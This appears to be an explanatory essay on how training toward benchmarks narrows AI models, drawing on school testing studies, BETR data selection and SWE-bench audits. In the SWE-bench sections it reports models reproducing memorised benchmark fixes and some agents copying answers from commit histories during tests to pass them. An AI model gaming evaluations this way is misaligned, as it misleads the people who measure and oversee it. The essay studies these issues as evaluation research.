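The broad pattern held when two people labelled 28 of the items by hand, but the ranking of individual items depended heavily on the method. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.67 for AI that works alone and 0.50 for AI that assists. Giving all five activities equal weight reduced the correlation for AI that works alone to 0.33. The researchers also acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, firms, students, scientists and safety. A company might pay a great deal for analysis that its employees would rather do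 themselves.

The cost estimates are more directly relevant to narrowing. They come from EvoLM, a family of small models trained with different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Haupt and colleagues used the four-billion-parameter versions. For each item, they fitted a straight line relating the probability of a correct answer to the amount of one kind of training, then used the price of that training to calculate the cost of an improvement.

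Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3 percent of the items, reinforcement learning 35.4 percent, and pretraining 14.3 percent. The median costs for these groups were $8,500, $104,000 and $250,000 per unit of probability, or a tenth of that for an improvement of ten percentage points. Haupt and colleagues therefore think a benchmark that weights all items equally may steer developers toward items they can improve by fine-tuning.

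This fits the condition that produces the most narrowing in the two-task example, but fine-tuning is not the same as test-specific training. All of EvoLM's fine-tuning examples were maths problems, yet fine-tuning also easily improved a HellaSwag question about tricks with trained dogs. The fine-tuning may have taught the model something general about answering questions, or the result may be chance. When items are ranked by how easily they improved, the margin of error for that question's place runs from 194th to 13,373rd, out of about 14,900.

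The prices are also rough. Haupt and colleagues put the cost of a fine-tuning example at $0.0002, but 250 tokens at the rate they cite, $2.40 per million, would cost three times as much. Correcting this would shrink the gap between fine-tuning and pretraining but not close it. The pretraining estimates rest on only three models. A more serious problem for the question of narrowing is that the researchers excluded items whose scores fell with more training, which are the items most likely to show harm to other skills.

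They estimated noise by training a model with 410 million parameters eight times, changing only the random seed. HellaSwag, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and ARC-Challenge were noisier than MMLU and MathQA, and HellaSwag had about three times as much noise as MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty. But a model this small gets most MMLU questions wrong. If it makes the same mistakes in every run, its scores are stable but don't measure ability precisely.

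Haupt and colleagues don't know whether either set of estimates would hold for the much larger models that companies sell. They also didn't observe any developer's decisions, so the audit suggests what a developer might gain by choosing one kind of training over another, but not whether developers act on that potential gain.

### Teaching to the test

Schools offer evidence about the response, because the same students often take one test that carries rewards or penalties and another that doesn't. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) studies Chicago, where public schools attached serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1996–97. Schools where fewer than 15 percent of students met national standards in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Students in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading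 and mathematics to move up a grade.

Scores rose sharply. By 2000, they were about 0.30 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in reading than expected from earlier trends and the students' backgrounds. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.) Comparable Midwestern cities showed no similar rise, and neither did the students' scores on a state exam that had no consequences under the policy.

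Scores rose most on the questions that teachers could most easily prepare for. On an identical form of the Iowa test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for computation and basic number concepts and by 1.7 points for more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. Scores in science and social studies, which didn't count, rose only a quarter to a half as much as those in reading and mathematics.

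In reading, the gains were similar for all question types but nearly twice as large at the end of the test as at the beginning. Jacob takes this as a sign that students kept trying for longer. Such a gain comes from using existing skill more fully, much as practice with lettered options helps a language model use knowledge it already has.

Chicago is better evidence that gains were narrow than that other learning suffered. Scores on the state exam kept rising, though no faster than before, and science and social studies also improved. Jacob concludes that there may have been no substantial trade-off between skills. This looks more like the last row of the two-task example, where specific training comes on top of general training. The state exam is an imperfect comparison, because before the policy it had been the more important of the two tests. Newspapers published its results, and the state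 had used it since 1995 to put weak schools on a watch list.

A randomized trial in Kenya avoids some of these problems. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools, half of which joined a programme that awarded prizes to teachers according to their students' results on government exams. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a typical monthly salary. The charity that ran the programme also offered all the students a separate exam, which did not affect the prizes.

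In the second year, scores on the government exams were about 0.14 standard deviations higher in the schools with prizes, a marginally significant difference. On the charity's exam, the difference was close to zero. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework, but schools held more exam preparation sessions. After the programme ended, the schools that had prizes no longer did better on the formula used to award them.

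About two-thirds of that advantage came from persuading more students to sit the exams, since the formula gave absent students very low marks. The evidence on learning is weaker than the contrast between the exams suggests, because the difference between the two effects was not itself statistically significant. The charity's exam that year was also mostly fill-in-the-blank, while the government exams were multiple choice, so practice with the format could explain part of the contrast.

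Rewards for test scores can improve performance on other tests too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* reports a committee's review of American programmes that rewarded or penalized schools. The review drew on a synthesis of 14 studies of state programmes and two studies of No Child Left Behind, the federal law that introduced such penalties nationwide. On a low-stakes national test, the average effect was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. This small gain does not fit the simple prediction that anything without a reward will get worse. The multitask model is consistent with the gain if work on the rewarded test also improves other skills or makes them easier to teach.

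### Developers, teachers and reputation

Developers resemble the teachers in these studies in some important ways. Their results are public, some qualities people want are hard to test, and practicing for the test can take fewer resources than improving more broadly. But developers can prepare far more intensively, because they can generate thousands of practice problems and train on them repeatedly, while a teacher has a limited number of lessons.

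In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the problem. Paying for test scores doesn't lengthen a teacher's day, so more time on arithmetic usually means less on something else. A developer that expects a high score to bring in money can buy more computation and train for both the benchmark and other tasks. It still faces limits, since its best researchers can't work on everything and further training can damage skills a model already has. But the argument depends on tasks competing with each other, and that competition is less certain in a company than in a classroom.

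A school can pay teachers a fixed wage instead of paying for test scores, and rely on their professional commitment. No one can do the same for a model developer, because its rewards come from customers and investors whom benchmark designers don't control.

The main reply to the argument also rests on those customers. People who use a model for their own work learn what it can do and may leave if it disappoints them, so a developer earns something from quality that no benchmark measures. In the two-task example, suppose that the developer's reputation earns it ρ for each unit of performance on task 2, in addition to its reward for task 1. With specific training as first described, it chooses g = 2/3 + 4ρ/3 and s = 2/3 − 2ρ/3. If ρ is ½, specific training falls to 1/3, and performance is 5/3 on task 1 and 4/3 on task 2. If ρ is 1, specific training falls to zero and performance is 2 on both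 tasks.

Reputation has less effect when specific training is more productive. If specific training is twice as productive and ρ is ½, the developer chooses s = 5/3 and g = 2/3, and performance is 4 on task 1 and 2/3 on task 2. The task 2 result is still much better than the zero that came from rewarding the benchmark alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give this reply some support in their analysis of who owns a business's assets, including hard-to-value assets such as customers' goodwill. A worker who doesn't own the goodwill may damage it to earn a sales bonus, so the employer should avoid strong bonuses. An independent owner would bear the loss, so strong rewards for sales are safer. The economists point to fast-food chains, where franchise holders pay at most 10 percent of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get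 no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A developer owns its reputation, so it is more like a franchise holder than a salaried manager.

But reputation protects only the qualities that customers notice and can trace to the model. A programmer will soon find out whether a model fixes bugs, but someone who asks for medical or legal information may never learn that the answer was wrong, and rare failures may affect few customers. Buyers have little experience of a new model and may have to rely on its benchmark scores. If the first few weeks bring in most of the attention and contracts, a reputation that takes months to form will do little to offset the incentive to narrow.

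In Haupt and colleagues' contest model, the prize depends only on the score, and customers' experience plays no part. Predicting how much narrowing to expect would require an estimate of ρ, which probably differs greatly between skills. Narrowing should be strongest where practice for the test takes little effort, transfers little and neglects something that customers are slow to notice.

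## The view that training toward benchmarks builds general ability

In the two-task example, narrowing did less harm when practice for the benchmark also improved other work. Some researchers expect this kind of transfer whenever a developer targets enough different benchmarks. They have argued this most fully for pretraining data, where developers have to choose which web pages to include.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, starts from the premise that every method of selecting data has a target, even if its designers don't name one. Developers often say they keep "high-quality" text, but nobody can rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article by quality without knowing what the text is for. In practice, developers tend to use benchmark scores to decide which text counts as high-quality. The DataComp-LM researchers, for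 example, built their dataset DCLM-Baseline with a small classifier that selected web pages resembling posts from a Reddit question forum and examples from a fine-tuning dataset. They chose those two references by comparing the benchmark scores that various candidates produced.

If developers are aiming at benchmarks anyway, they could do so openly and choose them carefully. The Apple researchers consider benchmarks reasonable targets because they reflect people's judgments about which tasks are useful. A single benchmark reflects a narrow judgment, but training text that helps with dozens of different benchmarks should also help with many other tasks.

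### Selecting web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions

The researchers call their method benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It has four steps:

1. They sample 10 million documents from a pool of web text, less than 0.1 percent of the total, and compute an embedding for each. They do the same for more than 14,000 questions from the target benchmarks' training sets.
2. For each question, they rank all the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score depends only on its best rank for any question.
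3. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the top tenth of the sample from the rest.
4. They run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10 percent of the pool's tokens.

The score of document j is S_j = maxᵢ v(r_ij), where r_ij is the document's rank for question i and v is higher for better ranks. A page about the Danube might rank third for a quiz question about rivers and four-millionth for a question about friction, and only the third place would count. The researchers also tried averaging over all the questions, which favours pages that are slightly relevant to everything. Average accuracy on their ten test benchmarks was 58.2 percent with this method and 62.2 percent with the best-rank method.

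A document reached the top tenth only if it was among roughly the 200 closest to some question. Even these documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to that question, so they were related to the benchmarks but rarely close to any item.

BETR deliberately trains on the test task, but the researchers tried to avoid contamination. They targeted the benchmarks' training questions, except for one benchmark that has only test items, which they split. They also removed text that shared n-grams with test items from one of their two data pools. Neither precaution changed the scores much. Average accuracy was 62.4 percent when they targeted test questions and 62.3 percent when they targeted training questions, presumably because both come from the same benchmark distribution.

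The n-gram search could have missed semantic duplicates of test items, and BETR favours text close in meaning to benchmark questions. The modest similarities suggest that such duplicates explain little of the gain, but they don't rule out some effect.

### Gains on the targets and losses elsewhere

The researchers trained more than 500 models and tested them on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. They summarized the results as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a model trained on the selected text needs half as much compute as one trained on the comparison text to reach the same accuracy. With BETR targeting the ten benchmarks, the multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 on one pool of web text and 2.5 on the other, or 2.1 overall. Compared with unfiltered text, it was 4.7.

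Gains were much larger on some benchmarks than on others. On the second pool, the multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, which tests school science, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of language understanding. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents.

They then aimed BETR at 39 other benchmarks that did not overlap with the ten. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool.

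| Training text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The model aimed at the 39 benchmarks provides the best evidence that broad targeting builds general skill. On ten untargeted benchmarks, it did about as well as the model trained on DCLM-Baseline, and on the second pool it did slightly better, with 66.6 against 65.9. When the researchers added the 39 benchmarks gradually, in two random orders, scores on the ten standard benchmarks stagnated through the first five targets and then rose fairly steadily as more were added.

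Compared with DCLM-Baseline, aiming at the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. The ten cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but the researchers conclude that they represent a narrow range of abilities, and cite the result as an example of Goodhart's law.

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because both of the other datasets had some connection to the 39 benchmarks. For the BETR model aimed at the 39, the researchers used all the available examples as targets, without separating training items from test items. The 39 also come from DataComp-LM's evaluation suite, which the designers of DCLM-Baseline probably used to compare their candidates. The result shows that the choice of target affects what a model is good at, but not that aiming at the ten made the model worse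 than one trained on unfiltered text.

Aiming at a single benchmark sometimes made a model worse overall. In shorter training runs of 140 billion tokens, the model aimed at HellaSwag scored 61.5 percent on HellaSwag but only 28.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent. The model aimed at MMLU scored 53.0 percent on MMLU and 50.8 percent on HellaSwag. A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0 percent across the ten benchmarks, and five of the ten single-benchmark models averaged less. The model aimed at all ten averaged 62.3 percent.

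The researchers also tested whether benchmarks make better targets than other kinds of text. Average accuracy on the ten standard benchmarks was 60.9 percent when they targeted the 39 other benchmarks, 55.9 percent when they targeted Wikipedia and 52.3 percent when they targeted code from GitHub. This fits the idea that benchmarks reflect useful judgments about what a model should learn.

But aiming at DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated maths questions, gave 60.4 percent, even though few of the test questions involve mathematics. The generated questions seem unlikely to capture much human judgment about which tasks are worthwhile. Part of the benefit may come from text that resembles questions and answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because aiming at the question-and-answer site StackExchange gave only 56.3 percent.

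Larger models may need less selection. The researchers found that keeping the top 3 percent of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 10 percent at around 10²² FLOPs, and they predict that 30 percent will be best beyond 10²³ FLOPs. They summarize the trend as F = 4·10⁻⁵·C^0.25, where F is the percentage to keep and C is the compute in FLOPs. Taken literally, the formula implies that there would be no reason to filter at about 4·10²⁵ FLOPs, where F reaches 100 percent.

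That is a long extrapolation from training runs of at most 6·10²¹ FLOPs, and the researchers caution that another formula might fit better at extreme scales. The trend toward lighter filtering was much slower when they fixed a model's size and trained it on more text, which is closer to commercial practice. They did not test code or languages other than English, or check whether the differences persist after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

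### Predicting one benchmark from others

The second argument for the view is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If the scores reflect a common ability, a developer who raises many of them may be improving that ability.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, agent tasks, images, safety and other areas. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, so the researchers tried to predict the rest.

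They first convert each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and then put all the benchmarks on a common scale. On that scale, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

x̂ = (average of m) + (average of b) − (overall average) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The two u values describe the model, and the two v values describe the benchmark. For instance, u₁ might be high for a model that is unusually good at coding for its overall level, and v₁ high for coding benchmarks. A program finds the values that best fit the known scores, rather than choosing them by subject. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points.

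They then looked for a small set of benchmarks that could stand in for the rest. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five scores, the median error was 3.93 points.

This figure is somewhat optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they were trying to predict. They also counted the five known scores, which could make up as much as 16 percent of the total, as predictions with no error. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier, plus five randomly chosen scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, though they again counted the known scores as perfect predictions.

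Even so, the benchmarks have a lot in common. In the reported scores alone, results on 131 of the 133 benchmarks rose with the researchers' measure of general capability. In a test that predicted scores on 43 benchmarks from scores on others, leaving out the others in the same category made no detectable difference to the prediction errors. Scores on other subjects therefore seem to predict a maths score about as well as other maths scores do.

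The researchers also report that two factors explain more than 90 percent of the variation between models, but they could calculate this only for groups of models with scores on all the same benchmarks. One of those groups had just six models, scored on 13 benchmarks. With so few models, a small number of factors will always explain most of the variation.

### Why benchmarks agree

Even a strong correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show that training for benchmarks builds general ability. Suppose one model has enough general ability to score 50 percent on any task, and its developer prepares it for every public benchmark, which adds 20 points to each score. A rival model has enough to score 60 percent, but less preparation adds only 5 points. The first model then beats the second by 70 to 65 on every benchmark, and a few scores are enough to predict the rest. But on a task for which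 neither developer prepared, the second model leads by ten points.

Developers have reason to prepare for many benchmarks, because their launch reports now often include 40 or more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite research that connects the second factor in benchmark scores to task preparation. Preparation that favours some kinds of task could appear in that factor, but preparing equally well for every benchmark would raise all the scores together and look the same as general ability.

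Scores might also rise together because some developers use more compute. A larger model trained on more text tends to be better at almost everything, even if nobody aimed at a benchmark. The general ability would then be real, but training toward benchmarks wouldn't have caused it.

Apple's experiments included ten models that were each trained toward a single benchmark but had the same size and length of training. Across these models, the correlation between HellaSwag and MMLU scores is about −0.1, or practically zero. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that developers can't count on training for one of these benchmarks to raise a model's score on the other, even if the two scores usually rise together in released models.

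This also limits the use of five benchmarks as a substitute for the rest. The prediction method is unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of any other model in the data, and a model trained for just those five benchmarks might be one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't recommend abandoning the other benchmarks, partly because benchmark results influence what developers try to improve.

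Agreement between benchmarks, however strong, cannot show how models perform on work that none of them tests. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, their goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work is good.

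More benchmarks of the usual kind wouldn't fill this gap. The gap also weakens the argument that benchmarks record human judgments about worthwhile tasks, because designers choose tasks partly for how easily they can grade them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. To find out whether training for existing benchmarks helps with less tidy work, researchers have to test models on that work.

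### Why benchmarks drove progress in the past

Benchmarks also have a strong historical record. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who helped propose equal preparation, has written a book about why they worked. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He agrees with the main criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and often fail to predict real-world performance. But he thinks anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked.

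Researchers mistakenly ignored the statistical advice to keep test data locked away. They put their test sets online and spent years competing for higher scores on them. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. One might expect so much competition to produce models that fit the quirks of the test and little else.

Hardt answers that the scores were unreliable but the rankings held up. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 study that built a new test set for ImageNet, the leading image recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Rankings on CIFAR-10 also largely match those on ImageNet. Researchers also created ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained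 the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

Researchers could therefore use a benchmark to find out which of two designs was better, even if they couldn't use it to predict how accurate either would be elsewhere. This was especially useful because, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers have always experimented freely and only benchmarks keep this in check. Benchmarks could also expose weak methods. On a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine.

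This history is better evidence that benchmarks help researchers find good methods than that they show what a finished model can do. In the ImageNot study, the researchers retrained every design on the same new data before comparing them, so the designs were equally prepared. The result therefore shows that good designs carried over, but not that finished models did.

Developers of language models choose their own data, and most people use the finished model without retraining it. The BETR method worked on both pools of text and for many different targets, but the strengths of each resulting model depended on its target.

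Hardt agrees that language models have changed the situation. A worse model may now rank higher because it "crammed better for the test", and he would correct for this by preparing all models equally. He also sees a problem with combining results from many tasks into one ranking. This is like combining votes in an election, for which no perfect method exists, and more diverse tasks make the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

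Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Two weaker models then join. They finish below both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A's average rank becomes 2, while B's is still 1.67, so B leads although neither A nor B has changed. A developer who wants a broadly capable model has good reason to aim at many different tasks, but that diversity makes it harder to say which model is best overall.

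## Whether benchmark gains carry over to other work

A model can do well on a benchmark and then disappoint the people who use it. Training for the benchmark may be to blame, but there are at least five possible causes:

- The training data contained the benchmark's items, so the gain is empty.
- The developer trained the model for the test task, and the skill doesn't extend to other work, so the gain is narrow.
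- The grading is faulty, for instance because it accepts wrong answers.
- The test setup was favourable. The evaluator may have given the model better tools or more computation than users do.
- The other work is simply harder, and any model would do worse on it.

Of these causes, only copied items and task training concern how the developer trained the model. To tell the causes apart, researchers give the model a second test that resembles the benchmark only in some ways. The table shows what they can conclude if the model does worse on the second test or fails to improve on it. A sibling task is a different task that uses the same ability.

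| Second test | Causes it can exclude | Causes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items of the same task | Task training and test setup, which should help equally on both tests | Copied items, harder items, more grading errors |
| A sibling task, before and after the training | Harder work and test setup, which stay the same | Copied items, task training, faulty grading |
| The same items in a changed format | Faulty grading and test setup, and harder work if the new format is no harder | Copied items, practice with the old format |
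| Real work | None | All five |

A good result on an unfamiliar kind of task is easier to interpret than one on fresh items, because it shows that the model has skill beyond the benchmark. A good result on fresh items shows that the model didn't memorize them, but not that its skill extends to other tasks.

Researchers used some of these designs on earlier models. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k tested models on new school arithmetic problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both among studies with matched controls. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 65 percent of the published physics questions in SciEval, a science benchmark, but only 26 percent of newly generated ones. Fodor attributes the difference to contamination, though the generated questions may also have been harder.

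### Copied fixes and faulty tests

Most of the evidence on recent models comes from programming, especially from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its 2,294 items come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each item starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. An agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the items and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

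OpenAI has since stopped using this version. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

Most often, the tests were too strict. In one item, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. Other tests check behavior that the issue doesn't describe. The original fix for one issue also resolved two others, and the tests cover all three, although the agent is shown only one.

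Flaws like these increase the advantage of having seen the original fix, because a model that hasn't seen it loses points when it chooses a different name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would account for about six points of its score if recall explains all of them. One problem, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, but it could have learned that from Django's release notes without seeing the fix.

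OpenAI also tested directly for memorized items. It had GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach each time. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some items. This is strong evidence that they had trained on benchmark items, so part of their scores may come from memorization.

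The best score on Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI did not measure how much of this rise came from memory, and it did not test the models on other tasks to see whether their gains were limited to the benchmark. Its audit therefore doesn't establish its conclusion that higher scores on Verified no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software development.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark of 731 public tasks. It had found some contamination in Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete fix. Within eight months, the best pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200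 of these broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

Models must be passing some of the broken tasks. If 30 percent are broken, a model that solved all the others would score 70 percent, so at least ten points of the best score come from broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete work probably account for much of this, since that was the fault engineers named most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. To pass the other broken tasks, a model has to supply details that the description leaves out or gets wrong. It might infer them from the surrounding code or recall them from the original fix.

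Both benchmarks have weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter ones, and pass rates fell by an average of 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 points on a subset of Pro. Unless the added tests reject some correct patches, many of the patches that originally passed were wrong. Weak tests inflate scores even if a model never trained for the benchmark, so these drops are not evidence that a gain from training is empty or narrow.

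Some models also found answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes. These points reflect no programming skill, but they result from the test setup. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe similar shortcuts in other agent benchmarks. They count a score as misleading only if an answer or other shortcut was available, the agent used it, and the grader credited the result.

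For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that AI agents had flagged. They checked each repair by having someone solve the task again without seeing the original solution. The cleaned benchmark has 642 tasks and should have fewer grading errors, but it can't show whether a model that solves its tasks is any better at other programming.

### New issues and disguised code

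A model can't have memorized the fix for an issue that didn't exist when its training ended. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on recent GitHub issues. The best combination of agent and model resolved 22.96 percent of the issues from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89 percent of those from other projects. Leading systems at the time had reported scores above 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

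The researchers suspect that developers had fitted their agents to the SWE-bench projects, since the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. But scores differ by only four points between the two groups of projects, and by nearly 40 between old and new issues. Copied items and difficulty could each explain part of the larger difference. Engineers had screened Verified for vague descriptions and bad tests, and unscreened issues would be harder for any model.

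*SWE-rebench* (2025) reduces this problem by collecting issues automatically over time, so researchers can compare a model's results on issues from different months that went through the same selection. The paper compares models' results on issues from January 2025, issues from March and April 2025, and Verified. DeepSeek's models did best among the open models on all three sets, so their lead did not depend on old items.

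In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the old items but disguised them. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fix without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated between the invented names and the real ones, so the original tests could still grade the patch. The table gives the percentage of issues that each model resolved.

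| Model and test | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 items from Verified | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 110 new issues | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Most of the drop came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. The agents also had to search much longer for the right code. On one Django issue, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

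Memory of the items probably explains some of the fall. In a separate experiment, experts gave each model an item's ID and small pieces of its description, then checked whether the model could supply details it had not been given. Every model did so for more than 65 percent of the items. Many of these details were only the names of files or functions, which a model that knows Django well might guess. For more than 18 percent of the items, though, the models recalled parts of the fix or its tests, which are much harder to guess. The fall was largest in the Gemini test, which used the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage.

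But renaming also takes away useful knowledge. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would be slower if all the names changed, but that wouldn't mean the programmer lacked skill. The result on new issues is meant to rule out the possibility that renaming simply makes the work harder. GPT-5.4 mini solved 19 of the 110 new issues with or without renaming, and renaming increased the number of steps it needed by only 8 percent, compared with 76 percent on Verified. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one model and very few solved tasks. A proportional drop as large as the one on Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, and random variation could mask a difference that small.

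Another result suggests that the disguise itself sometimes makes the task harder. Chen and colleagues also asked models questions about the code of three projects outside SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 when the code was disguised, although DeepSeek V4 Flash's barely changed.

On balance, the experiment shows that scores on Verified depend partly on familiarity with the projects. They probably include some empty gain, but the experiment does not suggest that most of the score is empty. GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower on new issues than on Verified, but disguising the Verified issues lowered its score by only 11 points. The new issues were probably harder, though the model might also have recognized some of the old ones despite the disguise.

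### Other programming tasks

As with arithmetic word problems, detecting a gain limited to one kind of task requires testing the model on a different task, not just on new items of the same kind. Fodor notes a similar problem with IQ tests, where people's scores rise with practice but become worse predictors of how they will do on other tasks.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether models trained on records of agents resolving issues had made only narrow gains. They built their tests from Django because it supplies 46 percent of the items in Verified. If the training had improved general programming skill, performance on other tasks in the same code should have been among the first to improve.

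They set three such tasks, each with 359 test examples. The model had to write a method (a function that belongs to a class) from its description, complete a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one using an error report. They also used 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, all added after October 2024. The table shows the difference in scores, in percentage points, between seven publicly released models and the models their developers started from. The SWE-bench scores come from the developers' own reports.

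| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
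| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other results were worse than before. Most strikingly, six of the seven models got worse at repairing methods, a task that seems close to resolving an issue.

Some of the declines are less serious than they look. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM sometimes failed to follow the instructions, so their worst scores partly reflect the form of their answers. Shibaev and colleagues also ran their Django tests without agent software, so a model that had learned to search a project and try out its changes couldn't use those skills. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since the models had only one attempt at each problem.

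Six of the seven models did slightly better at writing methods, which could be a sign of modest transfer. But four of those six started from the same model, so if that model scored low by chance, all four would look better.

Shibaev and colleagues fine-tuned two models separately on each of their own three tasks. All six trained versions improved on the task they were trained on, by between 5 and 23 points. On the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, they did worse than before in 13 of 18 comparisons. The models in the BETR experiments also became less broadly capable when the researchers targeted too few benchmarks.

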